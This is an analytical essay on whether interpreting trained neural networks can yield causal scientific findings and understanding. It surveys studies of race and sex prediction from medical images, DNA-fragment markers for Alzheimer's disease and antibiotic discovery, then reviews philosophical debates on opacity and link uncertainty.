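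In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader hopeful view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if their designs differ or they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends it to the human brain, but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

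How similar two models appear depends on how researchers measure similarity. One measure takes a set of items, such as 1,000 pictures with captions, and finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If an image model and a language model share four of the ten, on average, the score is 0.4, whereas unrelated models would score about 0.01. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the overall arrangement of the items. CKA is 1 when two models give the same pattern of similarities between all pairs of items.

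*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges the evidence from measures of overall arrangement. Scores can rise with model size for uninteresting reasons, for instance because larger models have more layers and researchers report the best match among them. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to estimate how high each score would be by chance, then corrected for it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the trend towards greater overall similarity. Larger models still matched more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

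Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match over layers. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question. The agreement about neighbours seems the safest result, and it may be enough for teaching by example. If two models place a photograph near the same ten others, a person could study those ten and try to learn what they share.

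*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. In language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, it found convergence mostly in the layers that process the input. The convergence was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The paper compares this with mammals, whose brains detect edges in similar ways but differ greatly in how they plan and act. It also found that untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared designs and data. That comparison doesn't quite refute the hypothesis, which predicts that better models are more alike than worse ones and could hold even if random networks are more alike still. The finding about hard problems is more worrying, because those are where people most need a model's concepts.

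Even if models agreed with one another, they might not agree with people. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between machine and human concepts may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but that it will widen as machines surpass it. This is plausible but not inevitable, because a program can also surpass people by calculating more with familiar concepts, as Schut and colleagues point out. Their results show that the best human experts can learn at least some concepts beyond current human knowledge. But Schut and colleagues selected those concepts for being teachable, so the results are weak evidence of what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

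Even complete convergence between models would not show what causes a phenomenon. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It suggests, more modestly, that models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data. Convergence can still help a biologist decide what to investigate. If networks trained at several hospitals with different scanners all depend on the same unnamed property of the retina, that property is less likely to be a fault in one scanner's images, and she has more reason to learn to see it and measure it in patients.

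## From a model's feature to a causal finding

Suppose a biologist has learned to see the unnamed retinal property that several networks depend on, and can measure it in patients. She has a new variable, but she doesn't yet know whether it has anything to do with why men's and women's eyes differ. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that explainability methods, combined with causal reasoning, let people extract causal mechanisms from models. To do that, a scientist has to:

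1. find out what the model relies on;
2. state it as a hypothesis about the phenomenon, precise enough to be wrong;
3. rule out confounders and artefacts, such as differences between cameras;
4. test the hypothesis on data that played no part in suggesting it;
5. intervene on the phenomenon and check whether the predicted change follows.

Scientists have got to different points on this list with X-rays, retinal photographs, blood tests for Alzheimer's disease and antibiotics.

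Most of their studies measure prediction by the area under the curve, or AUC. For a network that predicts sex, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and their averages differ by d standard deviations, then

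AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUC of 0.97 needs a d of about 2.7, and the best possible accuracy is then about 91%. Independent cues combine according to d² = d₁² + d₂² + …, so a few weak cues do not add up to a strong one.

### Recorded race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists know of no feature in such images that would reveal a patient's race.

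Gichoya and colleagues found little support for the obvious explanations. A network could infer race from body mass index if the groups differed in weight, but body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The patients' diseases and the density of breast tissue each reached only 0.61. Networks could still predict race after the researchers filtered out the fine detail or the broad shapes in the images, and they did not need to see any particular part of the body.

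These tests rule out each candidate as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out a combination of many weak cues. A cue with an AUC of 0.61 has an effect size (d) of about 0.4, so about 35 independent cues of that strength would together reach an AUC of 0.95. If such cues were spread over the whole image, removing any one region or level of detail would make little difference, which is roughly what Gichoya and colleagues found. This is only a guess, but if it is right, there may be no single cue to find.

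*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (William Lotter, 2024) reports that the networks' predictions of race depended partly on how hospitals had taken and processed the images, including their contrast and field of view. That part of the signal would be an artefact of hospitals and equipment, not a feature of patients' bodies. Neither study identified a cue that accounts for most of the accuracy.

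Researchers are therefore stuck on finding out what the networks rely on. Race is also a social category, so if they found the cue, they would still have to work out whether it reflected ancestry, living conditions or the hospital a patient went to. They can't yet design a test to separate these possibilities because they don't know what to measure.

### Sex in retinal photographs

*Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) describes a network trained on about 1.8 million retinal images. The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, age with an average error of 3.3 years, systolic blood pressure with an average error of 11 mmHg, and smoking with an AUC of 0.71. Attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction, highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of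 the sample and the blood vessels in 71%.

Two years later Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had replicated the result on sex. Other groups have since found the same signal, though it was usually weaker. Korot and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93, and an accuracy of 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Their network did worse on eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, which suggests that it relied partly on that area. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from ordinary clinical practice and obtained an AUC of 0.80. The AUC was 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina, so some of the difference between the sexes may lie in the depth of the retina, which a photograph shows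 poorly.

Because an attention map shows where to look but not what to look for, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) treated such maps only as inspiration in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes, so that it could not use sex differences in eye disease. They then had it alter photographs to look more typically male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. Delavari and colleagues used these images to form 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in men". They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and retested nine on another 400, and five held up.

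| Feature | Difference in the first 100 photographs | Difference in the next 400 | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel cover in men, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
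| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

The differences are in standard deviations. All of them shrank on retesting. This usually happens when researchers select the largest differences in a small sample, because chance has exaggerated some of them. Without the second set of photographs, the larger optic disc would have looked like one of the best discoveries.

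The five confirmed features are real candidates, but they are weak. If they were independent, their combined d would be about 0.55 and the AUC about 0.65, but they are not, because three of them describe the same network of vessels. The tests also slightly overstate the significance of the results, because they count the 500 photographs as separate cases when they came from only 367 patients. Two of the five features had p-values of 0.045 and 0.048 after correction for multiple tests, and these might not remain significant in a stricter analysis.

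Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists in a 15-minute lesson. When shown photographs of a man's retina and a woman's, the ophthalmologists picked the man's 51.6% of the time before the lesson and 65.9% afterwards. A group of 31 people with no medical experience of retinas improved just as much. The AUC measures accuracy at this same task, so the ophthalmologists had reached an AUC of about 0.66. The network scored 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another, which suggests that the ophthalmologists had learned most of what they could from it. But the lesson included 50 practice pairs with the right answers, and no group practised without hearing about the features, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the five features.

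A bigger difficulty is that Delavari and colleagues interpreted a weaker network, trained on only 3,306 images and with an AUC of 0.73 at best. It may never have learned whatever allows the larger networks to reach 0.97.

### Measuring the retina by hand

Another group started from anatomy that eye doctors already measure. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) used 42 measurements of each retina, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour at nine points. A regression on these measurements separates men from women over 40 with a reported accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 97% for Poplin's network. Both figures appear to be AUCs. The regression gave men an average score of 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group, which implies an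 AUC of about 0.81 but an accuracy of only about 74%. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school* also gives the result for young adults, 77.9%, as an AUC.

On average, women have more oval optic discs, vessels that run closer to the fovea, and a greener colour around the disc. These differences explain much more than the five that Delavari and colleagues confirmed, but still leave a large gap between 0.80 and 0.97. They also came from clinical knowledge, so nobody can be sure the networks use them.

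Eye size may be part of the answer. In both sexes, longer eyes tend to have more typically male retinas. Eye length is a possible route by which sex affects the photograph, not a confounder in the usual sense, because it does not influence anyone's sex. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found that the macula, the area around the fovea, is thinner in women even after adjustment for eye length, so length is probably not the only route. There is also evidence that networks use the macula. In patients with diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found that the highlighted areas were mainly the macula in women and the optic disc and large vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues cite a similar result from a network of a different design, although they had not noticed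 the macula in their own images.

Hormones are the main causal hypothesis so far. Yamashita and colleagues report that the measurements predicted schoolchildren's sex with a score of 56.3% at an average age of 8.5 years and 73.1% at 11.5, about when puberty starts. Female hormones seem to protect against high blood pressure and diabetes, so the researchers expected adult women with those conditions to have less typically female retinas. Instead, their retinas were more typically female. This pattern appeared only in women over 50, and the researchers suggest that high hormone levels might have protected these women until menopause. This explanation is possible, but they thought of it after seeing the data, and when they analysed all the factors together, only sex was related to the retinal score.

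The retinal work has produced hypotheses, confirmed some of them on new photographs, and checked a few alternative explanations, but nobody has tested the hypotheses by intervention. Comparing people's retinas before and after hormone treatment would come close to an intervention and might show whether hormones change any of these features in adults.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes a search in which studying a model led researchers away from what they expected. The company Prima Mente trained the model, a 7-billion-parameter network called Pleiades, on human DNA and the methyl groups attached to it, which help control which genes are active. The company then used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The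 biotechnology news outlet GEN reported a success rate of 89% for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so the researchers expected Pleiades to rely mostly on methylation. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into features, and found that nine of them accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragment. Some of the lengths that Pleiades represented most distinctively had a known meaning. For example, 167 letters is the length of the DNA in one nucleosome, where it wraps around a protein spool, plus the piece linking it to the next nucleosome.

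This suggested that fragment lengths alone should distinguish patients from healthy people, a hypothesis that anyone can test without Pleiades. The researchers computed seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the training data. They used these 11 to train a simple regression on 81 people, about half of them patients, and tested it on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. They repeated the procedure with other kinds of measurement.

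| Measurements used | AUC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, though its interval only just excludes 0.5. The evidence that it generalises better than methylation is weaker, because the intervals overlap widely and swapping a few patients could change the ranking. The report contains no replication by another group, and Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way.

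The researchers took some precautions against artefacts. The patients and healthy people in the training cohort were similar in age and sex, and the analysis used each person's relative rankings instead of absolute lengths to reduce differences between laboratory batches. The method scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which Goodfire takes as a sign that it may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had picked up a peculiarity in how clinics handled the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's. For example, if clinics let those samples stand too long, blood cells would break up and release their DNA. The result in the OPTIMA cohort is some evidence against such an artefact, but 25 people are too few to settle the question. Goodfire says that fragment length may track the disease or may correlate with a confounder.

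Even a reliable marker would probably be an effect of the disease. If a doctor filtered the short DNA fragments out of a patient's blood, we wouldn't expect her memory to improve. The cause, if there is one here, would be whatever makes her cells cut up their DNA differently. Goodfire suggests this might be disturbed control of gene activity, and says that establishing a mechanism would take laboratory experiments. Its report describes the method as a way to decide which hypotheses are worth testing experimentally, which seems about right.

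### Antibiotics

Interpretation has gone furthest in the study of bacteria, where biologists can test a hypothesis within days by adding a chemical to a dish. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether it harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results, then used the networks to score 12,076,365 other compounds.

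A chemist can't learn from a score alone what makes a compound work. Wong and colleagues therefore used a search program that trims atoms from a high-scoring molecule and looks for a small piece, called the rationale, that the network still scores highly. A rationale explains the network's score, but it may not be what makes the compound active. For example, if most of the active training compounds with a certain ring also had a chlorine atom, the network might score the ring highly even though the chlorine caused the activity. Chemists can check for this by testing new compounds that share the rationale but differ elsewhere.

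Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds and found that active ones were more common among those with a promising rationale. One group of compounds with a shared structure killed methicillin-resistant strains of *S. aureus* and, in mice, reduced the number of bacteria in skin and thigh infections. Treating bacteria with the compounds intervenes on the phenomenon itself and establishes that the compounds cause the bacteria to die.

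The network's rationale concerns the structure of the drug and does not explain how the compounds act on bacteria. To find the mechanism, the researchers studied treated bacteria in the laboratory and found evidence that the compounds disrupt the difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy.

Researchers can also use a model to propose a mechanism. *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* (Catacutan et al., 2025) reports a screen of 10,747 compounds that found one, enterololin, active against a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The researchers then used DiffDock, a network that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein. It predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that moves other proteins towards the cell's outer membrane.

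Masters and colleagues showed that similar models can place a molecule in a binding site that no longer has the right chemistry, so DiffDock's prediction needed testing. Catacutan and colleagues grew bacteria that had become resistant to enterololin and found that the mutations were mostly in the genes for LolCDE. They also measured how treatment changed the activity of the bacteria's genes, and used CRISPR to reduce production of the suspected target. The results agreed with DiffDock's prediction. The resistant bacteria are especially good evidence, since a change in the target altered the drug's effect. The researchers didn't need to interpret DiffDock to run these tests, because its ordinary output was already a hypothesis about a mechanism.

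The antibiotic researchers had two advantages over anyone studying the retina or Alzheimer's disease. Their training data came from experiments, so their networks were already predicting the result of an intervention. They could also test those predictions on bacteria and then on mice. Their success is therefore weak evidence that interpreting an equally good network for a slow human disease would reveal as much about its causes.

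### Starting with a causal graph

In all these cases, researchers trained a model to predict and asked about causes later. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman recommends the more direct approach of using machine learning for causal inference from the beginning. Scientists first establish a causal diagram and then estimate the strength of each arrow in it.

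Machine learning can help with the causal graph by testing whether two variables are independent once a third is known. A method by Sen and colleagues shuffles real cases to create artificial ones in which the two variables have no remaining connection, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of cases apart. If the classifier can't, the variables are probably independent given the third. Markov equivalence and hidden confounders still limit what such tests can show.

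For the strength of an arrow, Buijsman describes double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues developed. Let T be a treatment, Y the outcome and X the confounders, with

Y = θT + g(X) + E₁
T = m(X) + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are noise and θ is the effect of the treatment. One model predicts T from X, and another predicts Y from X. Subtracting the predictions leaves the part of the treatment and the part of the outcome that X does not explain. The slope of the second leftover against the first is the estimate of θ. Researchers fit the models on different cases from those they use for the slope, because a model that has memorised its own cases would leave misleading leftovers.

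Suppose doctors give sicker patients more of a drug. Let X be how ill a patient is, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

dose = 0.8X + E₂, with Var(E₂) = 0.36
recovery = 1 × dose − 2X + E₁

Each unit of the drug improves recovery by 1. But the slope of recovery against dose is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so the drug looks harmful. The best predictions from illness, X, are 0.8X for dose and −1.2X for recovery. Subtracting these from the actual values leaves E₂ for dose and E₂ + E₁ for recovery. The slope of the recovery remainder against the dose remainder is 1, the true effect.

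A perfect predictive model with every confounder among its inputs would also estimate such effects correctly, as in the smoking example. Buijsman therefore goes slightly too far in saying that ordinary predictive models can't do this because they leave out the arrow from X to T. Real models are imperfect, though, and the double method is less sensitive to their errors. If both predictions in the dose example are 10% too weak, it still gives 0.96. A researcher who instead subtracts an estimate of illness's direct effect that is 10% too weak, and compares what is left with the raw dose, gets 0.84.

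The method requires X to meet the backdoor criterion, which here means that X must include how ill the patients were. Without it, the estimate would again be −0.6. The method also requires some variation in treatment that X does not explain. If a hospital set every dose exactly by illness, there would be no leftover dose to compare.

Buijsman's main example is a study by Cao and colleagues of chemicals that break up oil spills. Double machine learning indicated that the chemicals speed up the decay of oil by making the microbes that consume it more numerous and more productive. The chemicals helped in salty water and did harm in fresher water. This is a causal explanation with useful detail, but the study started with a causal graph instead of learning one from the data. It used machine learning to measure causal links that scientists already had reason to propose, whereas under structure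 opacity the hard part is working out which links to propose.

Buijsman also considers extracting a small set of structural equations from an ordinary predictive network, with methods like Geiger's. Wu and colleagues did this for Alpaca, a language model, as it judged whether a price lay between two limits. Equations with at most two intermediate variables matched its behaviour in 85% of tests. Buijsman expects equations extracted from a disease predictor to inherit its confounding, so a pneumonia model would yield an equation in which asthma protects people. He regards such equations as candidates for further testing. The features found in retinas and DNA fragments are also candidates of this kind.

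### The case against requiring causes first

Some epidemiologists would go further and allow machine learning in their field only as a tool within causal inference. Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, argue that this rule would prevent discoveries. They compare two studies of sudden kidney failure in American veterans. One produced findings about whether particular factors, such as chemotherapy, were associated with a second episode. The other, by DeepMind, produced a predictive device. DeepMind adjusted a network in whatever way improved its predictions, using medical theory as a source of ideas for improving it. Epidemiologists would lose this second kind of work if every project had to begin with a causal hypothesis.

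The usual defence of the rule is that public health depends on interventions, and only causal knowledge can predict their results. A barometer reading helps predict the weather, for example, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Broadbent and Grote find this defence plausible, but reply that it doesn't justify forbidding people to try making such predictions without causal knowledge. Forbidding it would prevent anyone from finding a counterexample, just as a marathon that excluded women because its organisers believed women couldn't run that far would never show the organisers to be wrong.

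They also argue that a causal graph must use existing categories, because its variables are chosen before the analysis starts. But scientists often discover categories and associations together. Classing whales as mammals was worthwhile because it supports better predictions than classing them as fish. Obesity may be several conditions with different causes, and a graph that treats it as a single variable could never reveal this. A network that doesn't depend on the label might group people differently, and the new groups might respond differently to treatment.

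Broadbent and Grote add that obesity is hard to represent in such graphs, since being obese and avoiding exercise may each cause the other. That objection is weaker, because a graph can contain "weight this year" and "exercise next year" as separate variables. They also acknowledge that they had no example from classic epidemiology, so their case rests on analogies with chess, Go and clinical prediction.

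The retinal studies give them some support. Yamashita and colleagues chose their 42 measurements from what eye doctors already knew how to measure, and the AUC reached only about 0.80. Delavari and colleagues started with a network's images, but then described what they saw in terms of vessels, discs and brightness. The unexplained part of the signal may depend on a property that eye doctors have no measurement for. If so, no causal graph drawn today could include it, and an unrestricted network would be a sensible place to look for it.

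This argument is about where hypotheses come from, and it gives no reason to relax the tests that follow. Broadbent and Grote expect traditional epidemiology to investigate any new properties the networks suggest. If obesity turned out to be two conditions, epidemiologists could give each its own node in a graph and start looking for its causes separately.

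## Whether a surrogate can give scientific understanding

The studies of retinas and DNA fragments produced accurate predictions and some measurable candidate causes, but they have not confirmed a cause. Philosophers of science disagree about whether researchers with only these results already understand the phenomenon to some degree.

The disagreement is partly due to there being two kinds of understanding. Explanatory understanding is knowing why something happens, such as why a particular patient fell ill. Objectual understanding is grasping how the parts of a subject relate to one another. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, points out that some of these relations may be mere correlations. A doctor who knows that high levels of a protein usually accompany severe cases of a disease has a little objectual understanding of it, even if she can't say why the two go together.

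### A model whose parts stand for nothing

Florian Boge, who developed the idea of "model-opacity" with Grünke, argues that deep networks do not explain what they predict. His argument has three steps:

1. Scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model only if the model represents what produces the phenomenon, in concepts they can reason with.
2. In an ordinary trained network, only the inputs and outputs have a meaning that scientists gave them.
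3. The network is therefore an instrument for prediction, not an explanation.

To support the second step, Boge compares networks with traditional equations. Physicists describe a weight that bounces on a spring and gradually comes to rest by

x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0

Here x is the height of the weight, γ depends on friction, and ω depends on the stiffness of the spring. The same equation can describe a chemical whose concentration rises and falls, but then each symbol gets a new meaning. A small neural network computes

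y = w · max(0, Wx + b) + c

If scientists reinterpret the inputs x, the meaning of the output y changes too. But W, b, w and c are only numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit, and they have no meaning under either interpretation.

Boge accepts that a model can make wildly false assumptions and still help to explain something, as long as its parts represent things in the world.

He adds that people may not know how a network learned or what it learned, meaning which complicated property of the data its predictions depend on. To identify a mechanism from the network, scientists have to know what the inputs and outputs mean, find out what the trained network represents, and use background knowledge to connect that to a mechanism. They can't make that connection if nobody has the concepts that describe the mechanism.

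Boge thinks this could soon happen in particle physics. Physicists can train a network to compress and reconstruct collision data without telling it which events are interesting. Events it reconstructs badly may be signs of a new particle. If no existing theory fits those events, physicists could have a discovery they can't explain until somebody invents new concepts. That can take a long time, as it did for Michael Faraday, who needed about two decades to develop the idea of magnetic lines of force.

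Beisbart agrees with most of this but not with the claim that a network's parameters have no content. The parameters are easiest to describe as connections between artificial neurons, but they may still contain information about what produces the phenomenon. Researchers found features inside the protein model ESM-2 that match known biology although nobody had put them there, which supports his view. Boge answers that models are tools people use, so an "internal model" does not exist until somebody interprets the network. This part of the dispute seems to be about wording, because both philosophers think researchers have to do the interpreting.

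The possible gap between discovery and explanation is still a problem. A physicist might learn to recognise the strange events, as the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's unnamed concepts, without knowing what caused them.

### Schelling's checkerboard and link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, denies that opacity is the main obstacle. She starts with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked whether a city could become racially segregated without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. Each coin stands for a household that wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own kind and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. The process stops when no household wants to move.

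These households would accept being in the minority, yet the board ends up segregated. To see why, consider a household with eight neighbours, three of its own kind. Five of the eight (62.5%) are different, so it stays. If one of the three moves away, five of the remaining seven (71%) are different, so the household moves too. Its departure may then push another household over the limit.

Schelling's model provides a how-possibly explanation, which describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon. A how-actually explanation describes the mechanism that does produce it. When Schelling introduced the model, nobody had shown that the preferences it assumes cause segregation in real cities. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. In the early 1990s, W. A. V. Clark's studies of where people want to live reduced link uncertainty by providing limited evidence that preferences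 are an actual cause.

The model itself didn't change. Nor would anybody have understood segregation better by following coin number 267 around the board, or by learning which programming language a computer version used. From this Sullivan argues that not knowing the details of a model need not prevent understanding, while lacking evidence for the link does. She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

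| Network | Evidence that connects it to the phenomenon | Link uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises melanoma in photographs of skin | Extensive: doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to investigate | Low |
| "Deep patient", which predicts 78 medical problems from health records | Partial: some risk factors are well established, but the network also relies on stand-ins for disease | Higher |
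| Predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites | Poor: it relies partly on grooming and on how people pose | Very high |

"Deep patient" trained a neural network on the records of over 700,000 people and reported a 15% gain in accuracy. But the network did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The paper suggests that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to predict who will develop the disease. If so, the network probably relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests when it predicted other diseases.

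The third network, given several photographs of a gay man and several of a straight man, correctly distinguished the two 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. Sullivan replies that hormones don't explain grooming habits, and that much of the research contradicts the theory. The network's accuracy shows that the photographs contain information about orientation, but not where that information comes from.

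Under structure opacity, link uncertainty is high almost by definition, but evidence from outside the model can lower it. Sullivan suggests getting this evidence from further statistical models, long-term studies of patients and clinical trials. Of these, only a trial could show directly whether a protein drives a disease, as in world A, or merely accompanies it, as in worlds B and C.

The melanoma network is also a weaker example than it looks. Doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, but the appearance is mostly an effect of the disease. The network may help explain why a doctor should take a biopsy, which is one of Sullivan's claims for it, but it doesn't explain why the patient developed melanoma.

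Someone might also object that the outside evidence provides the whole explanation, which makes the model unnecessary. Sullivan replies that even after researchers have confirmed that people have certain preferences, Schelling's model still shows why those preferences are likely to lead to segregation. It can show this because anyone can follow how the moves add up. It is less clear that deep patient would explain anything more once doctors had found the causes of a disease. Sullivan adds that her main claim survives even if models are only temporary tools, since a better understanding of how the model works still wouldn't be necessary.

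### Does understanding the model matter?

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that a model needs a link to the phenomenon, but they deny that opacity is harmless. In one of Sullivan's comparisons, a climate scientist whose program calculates factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, doesn't need to know in which order the computer multiplies the numbers. Räz and Beisbart reply that she already knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody knows which function a trained network computes. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible inputs, and no short description covers the network's outputs for all of them.

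They also question whether deep patient provides a how-possibly explanation. Schelling's model describes how segregation could come about, but deep patient shows only that one model can predict many diseases, not how anyone could develop them.

Räz and Beisbart mainly argue that a network's predictions may be accurate for the wrong reasons. Researchers who don't know what the predictions depend on can't rule this out, so they can't use the network for a how-actually explanation. Räz and Beisbart cite the pneumonia model in which asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. This case only partly supports them, because doctors found the problem by reading the model but needed outside evidence, of the kind Sullivan has in mind, to explain it.

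Räz and Beisbart hope that a better theory of generalisation to new data will help networks provide scientific understanding. Nobody yet fully understands why networks generalise. Experiments show that they can memorise training images with randomly shuffled labels, so it is puzzling that the same networks learn useful patterns from correctly labelled images. Räz and Beisbart think that if mathematicians could prove a limit on a network's error, the network would be less likely to rely on spurious correlations.

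What a proof of accuracy shows about causes depends on which cases the proof covers. In world B, where the disease drives the protein, a proof that the prediction 0.6x has the lowest possible error on new patients would give no reason to think that the protein causes the disease. Only a proof that also covered interventions would give such a reason.

Sullivan thinks scientists would usually learn very little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. In her view, they also need a general idea of how it works and some check on what it relies on, such as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that affect the answer most. Such a map can reveal that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. Räz and Beisbart consider these maps too limited because each one describes the network's behaviour near a single image. They and Sullivan disagree about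 how much scientists need to know. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two other critics, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, Sullivan repeats that machine-learning models can lead to understanding as other scientific models do, but accepts that they start from data instead of a theory or hypothesis.

### Evidence without a mechanism

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that the comparison with Schelling is misleading. She proposes treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without explaining what produces them, as Balmer's formula does for the light of hydrogen. In her view, machine-learning models have a good empirical basis, and the obstacle to deeper understanding is "mechanism uncertainty", or not knowing which causal mechanisms lie behind the dependencies the model captures.

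Schelling's checkerboard model offered a mechanism but lacked evidence that it operates in real cities, so more evidence would help. The retinal network has already made thousands of correct predictions, but the mechanism behind them is unknown, and more correct predictions would not reveal it.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine-learning models with phenomenological ones. They argue that people who build such models can mostly ignore the theory of the field, although theory still has a weak influence. If so, the finished model's lack of a mechanism is unsurprising, since nobody needed one to build it.

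Jensen's diagnosis seems right for most of the networks in medicine. But her disagreement with Sullivan may be smaller than it seems. Sullivan says the evidence should connect the causes or dependencies a model uncovers to those operating in the phenomenon. If "dependencies" includes correlations, link uncertainty about a well-tested network is low, and Jensen is right that something else is missing. If scientists instead need evidence about causes, link uncertainty stays high until they know something about the mechanism, and the two terms mean nearly the same thing. Beisbart complains that the definition isn't entirely clear on a closely related point.

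### Beisbart's attempt at a reconciliation

Beisbart tries to settle the dispute by listing what explanatory understanding requires. His list draws on several existing theories. To understand why something happened, a scientist needs:

- an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to a statement of what happened, has no irrelevant parts, and includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism;
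- an explanation that is largely correct, although it may idealise a good deal;
- some acceptance of that explanation;
- the ability to reason with it, for instance to work out what would have happened in slightly different circumstances;
- a good reason to accept it.

He applies the list to a scientist who has trained a network and used it to make one prediction, such as tomorrow's weather. The network gives her an argument of a sort: the atmosphere was in this state today, it changes as the network's function f describes, so it will be in that state tomorrow. But the statement about f isn't a recognised law and doesn't identify a cause or mechanism. It might turn out to contain one if somebody could break f down into meaningful parts. Until then, the scientist has no explanation to accept or reason with. She is like a driver who trusts that a mechanic knows why the car won't start but hasn't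 heard the reason.

An ordinary weather simulation differs from a network even if its user can't follow the calculations. Its programmers put in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and apply to water in a pipe as well as to the air. Beisbart therefore thinks the central problem with a network is that we can't describe what it does in terms of the phenomenon, rather than that its calculations are complex.

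Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built into the network the assumption that forces act between pairs of bodies, along with Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart sums this up as "explanation in, explanation out". Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits without building in these assumptions, and their search for a formula did not find Newton's law in it.

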